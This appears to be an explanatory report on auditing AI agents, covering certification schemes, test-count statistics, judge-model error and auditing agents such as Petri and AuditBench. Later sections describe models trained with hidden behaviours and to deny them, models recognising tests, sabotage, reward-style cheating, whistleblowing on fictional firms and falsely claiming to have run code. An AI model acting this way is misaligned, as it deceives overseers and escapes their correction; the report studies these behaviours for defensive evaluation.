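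| What Article 17 requires | What ISO/IEC 42001 provides, according to BSI |
|---|---|
| A compliance strategy, including conformity assessment | No equivalent |
| Design checks and testing for each AI system | Requirements for the process, with controls the organisation can select |
| Procedures for managing data | Controls the organisation can select |
| Monitoring of the system after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
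| Reporting of serious incidents | No equivalent |
| Communication with authorities and notified bodies | No equivalent |

BSI sells standards and certification, so it has a commercial interest in companies adopting both. The comparison is still useful, particularly on testing and monitoring, where the Act applies to each system and ISO/IEC 42001 to the organisation as a whole.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July. They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* for the second date. Until the duties apply, a company can sell a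 hiring tool in the EU without an AI Act conformity assessment, so a missing CE mark does not show that anything is wrong with the tool.

### AIUC-1: testing the agent itself

In 2025, a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. It has more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. An accredited auditor reviews the company's controls once a year, much as in other certification. AIUC-1 also requires tests in which someone tries to make the agent misbehave. Schellman (2026), the first firm accredited to audit against AIUC-1, describes thousands of test scenarios that the testers base on real incidents.

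AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), gives the example of an agent that might attempt an unauthorised refund or use the wrong payment tool. The company has to show that it restricts the agent to approved tools, limits the agent's transactions and records the agent's actions. A tester then tries to get the agent to take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its task. At the insurer, an ISO auditor would ask how the company controls payments, while an AIUC-1 tester would try to get the agent to make an unauthorised payment.

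AIUC also warns against testing only the underlying model, because that risks an abstraction error. But not every control gets a practical test. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists controls under which a company must "implement or document" safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks and other catastrophic harm. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documents alone can satisfy some requirements on safety and society. For those requirements, AIUC-1 may be little better than a checklist.

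The certificate lasts 12 months, and according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, the agent must undergo tests at least every three months to keep it valid. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest test results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Quarterly testing is much better than an annual visit but still slow for the insurer, because testing all 200 agents four times a year would cover 800 of the 5,200 versions, or about 15%.

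In its submission, AIUC recommends that financial institutions reassess an agent after any material change, such as new model versions, instructions, data sources, tools or permissions. Almost every update at the insurer would change at least one of these. AIUC prefers targeted reassessment where a company can show that the rest of the system is unaffected, which would reduce the work. Still, following its advice would mean checking the insurer's agents about every two weeks.

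AIUC revises the AIUC-1 standard every quarter so that it can cover new kinds of attack soon after they appear, whereas ISO standards usually take years to change. But two AIUC-1 certificates from the same year may be based on different requirements, so a buyer comparing two suppliers would need to know which version each one met.

The buyer also needs to know which agent the tests covered. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company decides what counts as one and which to certify. The insurer could submit its travel policy agent, which only answers questions, and leave out the claims agent that can authorise payments. It could then truthfully write "AIUC-1 certified" on its website, and most customers would assume that the certificate covered both agents.

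Some companies combine several schemes. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 Type II report and an AIUC-1 certificate. In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, including the quarterly tests (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). The two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Desai calls it a promising step, but Schellman sells both services.

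Combining the two makes sense because the accountant examines controls that the AIUC-1 tests may miss, and the tests cover behaviour that SOC 2 does not. Buyers should still consider the two results separately, because an accountant's favourable opinion on a company's controls is not an opinion that its agent behaves well, even if the company presents both results under the AICPA's name.

The bigger concern is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests and issues the certificates, and is also active in insurance for the agents it certifies. With ISO/IEC 42001, separate organisations write the standard, accredit the certifying body and issue the certificate. Schellman also describes AIUC as helping clients find and fix gaps before it certifies them, which comes close to the consulting that ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids. Combining these roles can speed up the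 work, and quarterly revisions would be difficult otherwise, but it leaves no outside body in a position to tell AIUC that its tests are too easy.

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused expensive failures. The argument is strong if AIUC pays the claims. But according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, AIUC earns commission on a partner insurer's business and does not carry the full risk. Commission rises with the number of policies sold, which gives AIUC a reason to certify more agents. AIUC could still lose the partner after a run of large claims, but only after the certified agents had done the damage.

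## How many tests a claim needs

An AIUC-1 certificate is based partly on thousands of test scenarios. Whether that is enough depends on the claim. A few dozen tests can show that an agent fails often, but showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 conversations takes about 3,000 tests, even if it passes every one. It takes more if the tests resemble each other or the scorer makes mistakes.

### When no test fails

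Suppose an agent fails in a share p of its conversations and an auditor tests it n times. If the tests are independent, meaning that one result doesn't make another more or less likely, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean result:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. At any failure rate above 3/n, n tests would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact counts in the first three rows below.

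| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 100 |

After 3,000 clean tests, the insurer could still have 1,000 failures a day across its million conversations. They could all come from one agent, if it failed in a fifth of its 5,000 daily conversations. To support a claim about every agent, the auditor has to test each one separately, and testing every version would take 5,200 × 2,995, or nearly 16 million, tests a year. Reading 1,000 transcripts per agent, as the auditors did in the earlier example, would give a bound of 0.3% at best, three times the insurer's criterion.

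Requiring zero failures also rejects many good versions. A version that fails once in 2,000 conversations has half the failure rate the criterion allows, but only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 tests without a failure. The auditor can allow some failures by running more tests. One failure in about 4,740 tests, or two in about 6,300, gives the same 0.1% bound.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this arithmetic to eight widely used sets of safety tests. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed for a 1% bound, but even the largest, with 2,100, falls short of the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would show no failures on AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests, 59% of the time. Kaur works for a security vendor's research lab, which has an interest in more testing, but the calculation is easy to check.

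Sampling alone is impractical for very rare failures. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that bounding the failure rate at one in a billion would take about three billion clean runs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to extrapolate instead. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, then use the growth of the highest probabilities to forecast the risk over more queries. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Such forecasts can help a developer decide what to fix, but they assume that the pattern continues, and the rule of three does not need that assumption.

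### When some tests fail

With k failures in n tests, the auditor can calculate an exact binomial interval. The upper limit U is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower limit L is the rate at which k or more would:

Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n,i) · U^i · (1 − U)^(n−i) = 0.025

Σ (i = k to n) C(n,i) · L^i · (1 − L)^(n−i) = 0.025

Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. Software solves both equations instantly. (The rule of three puts the whole 5% on the upper side because a clean result has no lower limit to find.)

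In the certification example, auditors examined 40 of the insurer's updates and found three without a test report. The exact confidence interval for the share of updates without a report runs from 1.6% to 20%, so between roughly 80 and 1,060 of the year's 5,200 updates may lack one. The three missing reports prove that the insurer breaks its own rule, but a sample of 40 is too small to estimate precisely how often.

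Many evaluators use a quicker method that adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed rate. For 4 failures in 328 tests, it gives an interval of 0.03% to 2.4%, while the exact interval is 0.33% to 3.09%. With no failures, it gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that the agent is certain never to fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that such error bars are usually much too small when there are fewer than a few hundred tests.

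### When the judge makes mistakes

So far, the calculations assume that somebody recognises every failure. A person who spent two minutes on each of 2,995 transcripts would need about 100 hours per version, so auditors often use a judge model, an AI model that scores the transcripts. Let s be the judge's sensitivity (the share of real failures it flags) and c its specificity (the share of good answers it passes). Then:

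observed rate = s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p)

The first term is the real failures the judge catches, and the second is the good answers it flags by mistake. Suppose an agent has a failure rate of 0.1%, and its judge has s = 0.8 and c = 0.99. The observed rate is 0.08% + 0.999%, or about 1.08%, almost eleven times the true rate. About 93% of the flags are false alarms. In 3,000 tests, the judge would flag about 32 transcripts, of which two or three would be real failures.

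Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

p = (observed rate + c − 1) ÷ (s + c − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which statisticians first developed for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues estimate s and c from human-labelled examples and widen the interval to allow for errors in those estimates. In their simulations, 95% intervals based on the judge's uncorrected results almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

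The correction works much less well when failures are rare. If the judge's specificity were 0.991 instead of 0.990, the same observed rate would imply a failure rate of 0.23%, more than twice the criterion. If it were 0.989, the estimate would be negative. People would have to label about 38,000 good answers to measure specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, far more than the 3,000 tests the judge was supposed to score. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, 200 labelled answers gave an interval ten percentage points wide, which may be narrow enough to compare two chatbots but is far too wide to test a criterion of 1 in 1,000.

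They also asked whether people should label a random sample and ignore the judge. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, human labels alone gave more precise estimates than any of the seven judges they tried. On an easier benchmark, a judge did better. Their formula implies that at a failure rate of 0.1%, a judge is worth using this way only if it is correct about 99.9% of the time on both good and bad answers.

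It is usually better for a person to read every transcript the judge flags. At two minutes each, 32 transcripts take about an hour. This review removes the false alarms but not the missed failures, so a clean result gives a bound of 3/(s·n) instead of 3/n. With s = 0.8, the auditor needs about 3,750 tests rather than 3,000, and also needs enough known failures to measure s.

### Tests that resemble each other

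Few auditors write 3,000 unrelated tests. They, or an AI agent working for them, usually write some scenarios and then vary the wording, the customer or the policy. If an agent handles one version of a scenario correctly, it will probably handle the others correctly too, so each extra variant tells the auditor less than a new scenario would. For groups of m tests whose results have correlation ρ within a group, the effective number of tests is:

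n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the auditor writes 120 scenarios with 25 variants each, and ρ is 0.1. The 3,000 tests give about as much information as 880 independent ones, so the rule of three gives a bound of roughly 0.34%, instead of the 0.1% it would give for 3,000 independent tests. Adding more variants wouldn't help much, because with 120 scenarios and this correlation the effective number can't exceed 1,200 (120 ÷ 0.1). Kaur warns against putting the effective number into the exact binomial interval, which requires a count of real independent tests. The 0.34% is therefore only a guide, and a published result should use a model that includes the correlation, such as the beta-binomial.

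Repeating the same prompt has similar limits. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that more than about 20 to 50 repetitions added little precision. Ignoring such repetition can make results look much more precise than they are. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a statistics library for AI evaluations, correct standard errors can be more than three times the ones evaluators usually report, and tripling the standard error reduces precision as much as discarding eight of every nine tests.

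The failure rate also depends on what the auditor counts. The 4 failures in 328 tests above come from Anthropic's published description of an older model, Claude 2, which Kaur re-examined. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, but reported the number of prompts with a harmful response. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response matters too, but nobody can calculate it from the published figures.

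*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, draws a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs wider error bars. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An auditor who runs 120 scenarios thousands of times will learn a great deal about how the system handles those scenarios, but not much about how it will handle a new one from a customer.

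One advantage of reusing questions is that the insurer could give the old and new versions of an agent the same ones and compare their results on each question. This removes much of the noise caused by some questions being harder than others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that paired comparisons can detect differences several times smaller than unpaired ones can. If the agent is updated every two weeks, the insurer could use them to notice with relatively few tests that something has got worse, although they don't show whether either version meets the criterion.

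Safeguards can be correlated as well. Suppose a filter and a human reviewer each miss 1% of bad answers. The reviewer may miss exactly the answers that the filter misses, so *R-BED* uses the smaller of the two rates, here 1%, as the safe limit on how many get past both. Multiplying the rates to get 1 in 10,000 is correct only if the mistakes are independent.

### Tests that can stop at any time

Auditors often stop testing when they think they have enough evidence, or run more tests when a result is close. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) explain in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that this invalidates ordinary error bars, which hold only when the number of tests is chosen in advance. An auditor who recalculates an ordinary p-value after every result, and stops as soon as it falls below 5%, will eventually reject even a true claim.

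Sequential tests avoid this problem with a running score that starts at 1. To test the claim "the failure rate is at most p0", the auditor picks a higher rate q that would be worth detecting. After each test, the auditor multiplies the score:

- after a failure, by q/p0
- after a pass, by (1 − q)/(1 − p0)

The auditor rejects the claim if the score ever reaches 20. With p0 = 0.1% and q = 1%, a failure multiplies the score by 10 and a pass multiplies it by about 0.991. Two failures in the first 179 tests are enough to reject the claim, since 10 × 10 × 0.991^177 is just over 20.

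*Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) describes such a score as a gambler's wealth. The auditor starts with $1 and bets against the claim. If the true failure rate is exactly p0, the average multiplier is p0 · q/p0 + (1 − p0)(1 − q)/(1 − p0) = q + (1 − q) = 1, so the game is fair. If the true rate is lower, the auditor loses money on average. Someone who plays a fair game with $1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. An auditor who rejects the claim only if the score reaches $20 can therefore check the score after every test and stop at any point, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true claim.

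The choice of q still matters. With q = 1%, the score tends to grow only if the true failure rate is above about 0.4%. An agent that fails in 0.2% of conversations violates the criterion but would probably go undetected. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) adjusts q as results arrive, which is valid as long as the auditor sets each value before seeing the next result.

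Failing to reject a claim doesn't prove it. To show that an agent meets the criterion, the auditor can run a second score against the opposite claim, that the failure rate is at least 0.1%. If the auditor bets on a rate of 0.01%, this score needs 3,327 passes in a row to reach 20, slightly more than the 2,995 required by a fixed test. Each failure divides the score by 10, and the agent needs about 2,560 more passes to make up for it. The auditor therefore needs thousands of tests to approve a good version, but only a few hundred to reject a very bad one.

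Sequential tests suit repeated audits because evidence can build up across visits. An auditor can multiply scores from different times and the result is still valid, according to *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026). If the insurer's claims agent scores 5 in March and 4 in June, neither score is enough alone, but their product, 20, lets the auditor reject the claim that the agent met the criterion throughout. The auditor still can't tell which version failed to meet it.

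The insurer has 200 agents, however, so a 5% error rate for each could produce ten false rejections. Raising the threshold from 20 to 4,000 keeps the chance of any false rejection below 5% but slows detection. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) develops tests for monitoring many data streams at once.

### How many tests the newer methods save

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, reports the largest savings. Its software stops testing once the estimate is precise enough, by default when a 97% interval is less than five percentage points wide. In nine experiments of about 2,000 planned trials each, it would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the trials with little change in the final scores. But five percentage points is 50 times the insurer's entire criterion. As a safeguard, when the measured rate is below 1%, the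 software treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so testing continues for longer. In one simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time, so an auditor shouldn't treat them as exact guarantees.

Choosing more informative questions also reduces the number needed, particularly for someone who has tested similar systems before. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, used the results of 2,200 older models to predict which questions would be most informative about 2,200 newer ones. With complete past results, each question they chose was as informative as four to five random ones. With no past results from the benchmark being used, each was as informative as at most 1.32 random ones. The insurer tests a new version of each agent every two weeks, so it would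 soon have plenty of past results. But the method helps most with questions that a model might get either right or wrong, and an agent that meets the criterion gets almost every question right.

Other results are more modest. The method in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reduced squared error by up to 28% compared with random selection. Hsu and Shekhar found that random selection sometimes beat their own adaptive rules. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for shortening evaluations, concludes that how much early stopping shortens an evaluation depends on how difficult the decision is.

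Zhou and colleagues let the auditor search for weak spots. They audited an AI system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and drug use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in the worst category. Their automated auditor looked for any sizeable group of cases with accuracy below 83%, and learned to concentrate on the weak categories. In their experiments, the method sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 cases, because failures in the weak groups were common. In simulations with a planted weakness, auditors following a fixed plan often missed it and passed the system, so a pass shows only that a particular auditor found no weakness using a particular strategy.

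### What more tests cannot repair

All of these formulas apply only to the kinds of situations from which the auditor drew the tests. If the insurer's staff, who know what the policies say, write the questions, 3,000 tests without a failure don't show how often the system would fail with customers who don't know the policies. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The test prompts may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test.

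*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes more realistic tests built at OpenAI, in which a new model writes the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, these tests predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. The researchers could compare them with deliberately difficult prompts only on disallowed content, such as sexual material, where the new tests were right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%. Over all 20 types, however, the predicted rates were no better than assuming that nothing would change. The worst error was for a form of cheating called "calculator hacking", where the researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the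 prediction. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one, so a bigger sample would not have corrected them.

Random samples of real conversations offer some protection against failures that nobody thought to test for. A type of failure in more than 0.1% of conversations will probably appear at least once in a sample of 3,000. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) develops bounds for many unseen types at once. But someone still has to notice the failure. When the insurer's cancellation agent wrongly reports that a customer has cancelled, the claims agent rejects the claim and correctly explains that a cancelled policy doesn't pay. A judge that compares this answer with the policy documents will pass it, no matter how many transcripts it reviews.

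## AI agents that audit other AI systems

An auditing agent is an AI system that plans and runs tests on another AI system, called the target. It can pose as a customer, hold a long conversation with the target and adapt its approach to the replies. A fixed list of test questions can't do that, and people can do it only slowly. Anthropic released an open-source auditing agent called Petri in October 2025, arguing that models have far more possible behaviours than researchers can test by hand.

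Developers and governments already rely on such agents. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models sabotage AI research. It is harder to establish how often these agents miss faults and whether the systems they test behave normally during testing.

### How Petri runs an audit

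A person first writes a seed instruction, a short, plain-language description of what to test. For the insurer, it could be "Find out whether the claims agent rejects a valid claim after another agent wrongly reports that the customer has cancelled." One person can write dozens of seed instructions in a day, and Petri runs them in parallel.

An AI model called the auditor model then makes a plan. It invents a customer with a name, an insurance policy and a burst pipe, and writes the target's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model. The auditor model also writes the customer's messages and makes up the database results when the target looks up the policy, so the exchange looks to the target like ordinary customer service.

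The auditor model can also rewind the conversation. If the claims agent asks for proof of the cancellation, the auditor model can go back a few messages and try a more detailed report from the cancellation agent. Rewinding makes the search much more efficient because it keeps the parts that worked. However, a failure found this way may be rare in practice, since a real customer cannot take back a message. A conversation lasts at most 30 turns unless the user changes the limit.

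When the conversation ends, a judge model reads the transcript. In the current version, documented in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the judge can score 38 aspects of the target's behaviour from 1 to 10. These include unprompted flattery, concretely dangerous behaviour, and signs that the target has detected that it is being tested. The judge also justifies its scores by citing specific messages, so a person can check a score without reading all 30 turns.

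People then read the transcripts with the worst scores. This step is easy to skip when there are hundreds of transcripts, but a bad score may result from an error by the auditor model. If the auditor invented a policy that contradicts itself, the claims agent's strange answer may have been reasonable. Anthropic finds that Petri is most valuable when researchers both track the scores and read transcripts carefully.

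In an early experiment, Petri placed models in fictional companies with evidence of wrongdoing in the files, and some models tried to report the company to outsiders. Anthropic's researchers then changed one detail at a time and found that models reported less often when they had less freedom to act or when the company's leaders weren't involved. But some models also tried to report companies for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. The transcripts suggest that the models were partly following a familiar kind of story, whereas someone who saw only a "whistleblowing" score would have thought they were weighing up harm.

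Audits with simulated tools also can't detect faults in the real system's connections. If someone connected the insurer's claims agent to last year's policies, the audit would miss the error because the auditor model makes up the database. The audit tests how the agent behaves in a given situation, so the insurer still has to check the real connections separately.

### The size of a run, and what the scores mean

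Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a full run of the second version, which used 181 seeds, 70 of them new. Two auditor models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, each worked through every seed once, producing 362 transcripts per target. Three judge models from three companies each scored every transcript, giving 1,086 scores per target.

Using models from different companies is sensible because a single auditor or judge might share the target's blind spots. But all 1,086 scores come from the same 181 situations, so they are far from independent. An auditor would also have to correct for the judges' mistakes before reporting a failure rate.

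A Petri run is closer to red-teaming than to measuring a failure rate. Anthropic warns that the scores mean little in absolute terms, because they depend on how many of the seeds give the target an opportunity to misbehave. The same model will get a higher deception score if half the seeds give it a chance to deceive someone than if a tenth do. The scores are more useful for comparing targets on the same seeds. The insurer could use them to see whether Tuesday's version of the claims agent is worse than the previous one, but not to show that it gives fewer than one wrong answer in 1,000 conversations.

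Even comparisons between models need care. In the tool's first release, which covered 14 models and 111 seeds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored as the least misaligned overall, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Anthropic made both the tool and Sonnet 4.5, though it acknowledged that the model's tendency to speculate about being tested complicated the comparison. UK AISI, which does not sell models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6, but noted that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios.

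With version 3.0, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation tools, so that people would see the results as neutral. Meridian Labs now describes Petri as a collaboration with UK AISI's red team, based on Anthropic's original work. The handover removes one conflict of interest, but a developer that runs Petri on its own models still decides which seeds to use and which results to publish.

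The new version also separated the auditor from the target in the software, so users can change each independently. It added a link to Bloom, a tool for studying one chosen behaviour in depth, whereas Petri tests broadly for many. It also added Dish, an add-on that runs tests with the model's real system prompt and the real software around it, mainly to make the tests harder for the model to recognise. For the insurer, Dish would also bring the test closer to the agent that customers use.

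### Testing the auditor with planted faults

An insurer that gets a clean result from an auditing agent needs to know how often the agent misses faults. Nobody knows this for an ordinary model, because there is no complete list of its faults. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a model and see whether an auditor can find it.

In an early version of this experiment, four human teams examined a model that Anthropic researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective, and three of them found it. Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat the test once they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic replaced the people with auditing agents, which start each attempt with no memory of the last. It reported that these agents could reliably flag concerning behaviour in many settings. Only a handful of models with planted faults existed at the time, so the results were weak evidence about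 auditing agents in general.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger collection of models, each made by training the openly available Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of the behaviours are obvious, such as always flattering the user. Others appear only in particular circumstances. One model gives only praise to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else, and another slightly favours Russia's interests when it discusses foreign policy.

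The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, with example conversations that show it or with documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit the behaviour when asked. These combinations produced 56 models.

The auditing agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It questioned each target until it had written 25,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words), then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model decided whether any of the ten was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each target with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 attempts.

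| What the agent could use | Share of attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Conversation and "honesty" steering, which alters the target's internal activity | 22.3% |
| Conversation and a helper that starts the target's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Conversation and a helper that has the target write users' messages | 53.2% |
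| Conversation and a helper that has the target continue pieces of text | 58.0% |

An agent that only talks to the target usually fails to find the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues put its success rate at about 37% in their blog summary. An agent with the best tools succeeds a little more than half the time.

The benchmark measures missed faults reasonably well but hardly measures false alarms. The rule of ten guesses makes the success rates look better than they would in a real audit, because an agent that lists nine imaginary faults and one real one counts as successful. At the insurer, engineers would have to investigate all ten. All 56 models also have a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

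Repeating the audit helps less than the average success rate suggests, because the agent finds some behaviours much more reliably than others. If it found five of the 14 behaviours every time and the other nine never, its success rate would be about 36%, and a hundred more attempts would find nothing new. The real results are less extreme but still very uneven. With conversation alone, the agent found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, and its habit of agreeing with users who are wrong in only 17 of 64.

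Petri's transcripts had almost the opposite effect, with 37 and 41 successes for the same two behaviours. At the time, Petri's standard seeds mostly offered chances for high-stakes sabotage, which has little to do with animals. An insurer that used only those seeds would probably learn much more about sabotage than about how its AI system handles cases involving burst pipes.

### Why good tools don't always help

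In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues first tested each tool on its own by checking whether its output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test made little difference to the audit when the agent used them. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations.

Agents often don't use the tool. In two thirds of its attempts, the agent never asked the target to continue a piece of text, although it could have. The three helpers in the table solve this by making the decision for the agent. Each uses another AI model to write many varied prompts, runs them all and gives the agent the results. Without the helpers, the same three techniques did no better than conversation alone (34.5% to 35.0%), so most of the improvement came from using each technique often and with enough variety.

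Tools can also distract the auditing agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the target about a third as many questions of their own as agents that did not, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering was worse, because a steered model often confessed to faults it did not have, and the agent ran out of time investigating them. Human auditors have the same problem when a client sends them hundreds of documents and only one is important.

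An agent can misinterpret good evidence. One planted behaviour makes the model more excitable as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery. In another case, the model was planted with the fault of writing programs that give the expected answers to the tests without solving the problem. A tool that looks inside the target showed activity related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the fault.

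Tools that examine the target's internals sometimes helped a great deal. One planted behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation, which appears only when the conversation turns to specific laws. On one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent succeeded in one of 16 attempts with conversation alone. It succeeded in eight with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable topics, because the tool listed topics such as AI governance that the agent could then ask about. But a helper that used only prompts succeeded in 15 of 16. Providing access to a model's internals is a greater burden on the auditee than providing a chat window, so it matters that the less burdensome kind of access did better here. Stronger agents may use internal evidence more skilfully than Haiku 4.5 did, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow.

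### From planted faults to natural ones

The faults in the insurer's claims agent will come from ordinary training, vague instructions or a badly described tool, not from someone planting them. It isn't clear that an auditor that finds planted faults will also find these.

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Training a model to have one specific behaviour tends to change a small and recognisable part of it, whereas a natural fault may be spread more thinly. AuditBench supports this concern. Its success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, averaging 51.3% across tools for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Because changing the planting method can more than halve the success rate, these results are a poor guide to the rate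 for faults that nobody planted.

In other ways, planted faults may be harder to find than natural ones. Researchers trained the AuditBench models not to admit their behaviour, but most models with natural faults have had no such training. A claims agent that misreads flood exclusions, for example, will show the error to anyone who asks about floods. Natural faults can also turn up during the benchmark, since the researchers did not remove the original model's oddities, and an auditing agent gets no credit for reporting them.

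*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tests a method on both kinds. The auditor collects a few hundred blatant examples of an unwanted behaviour and briefly finetunes a copy of the finished model, which means giving it extra training, on those examples. This training adjusts only a small random share of the available parameters (the numbers that training changes). If the model already has the behaviour hidden in it, it should pick it up quickly despite this restriction. Otherwise, it should need more training or more parameters.

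To compare models, the researchers divide one score by another:

recovered elicitability = behaviour score after training a share of the parameters ÷ behaviour score after training all of them

A value near 1 means that the restriction had little effect, which suggests that the behaviour was already there. The auditor must compare this value with the value for a similar model, or for another behaviour that the model is not known to have. The share of parameters must also be large enough that some models can learn the behaviour, but small enough that others cannot.

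The first tests used five models with planted behaviours that appear only when the instructions suggest that nobody is checking. Limited-parameter finetuning distinguished these models from clean ones, which ten existing techniques for drawing out hidden behaviour could not do. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on, even though the training examples were related to the planted behaviours but did not show them directly. For the model sceptical of AI laws, for instance, the examples were dismissive of internal safety checks.

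The tests on natural behaviours are more interesting for an auditor. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express something like emotional distress after several rounds of difficult conversation. With only 15% to 25% of its parameters trained, Gemma learned to do this openly, while two models without the tendency fell well short of what they had reached with full training. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code that it cannot run. With 5% of its parameters trained, its recovered elicitability for this behaviour was 0.64. The score was 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, neither of which a large earlier search had found in the model.

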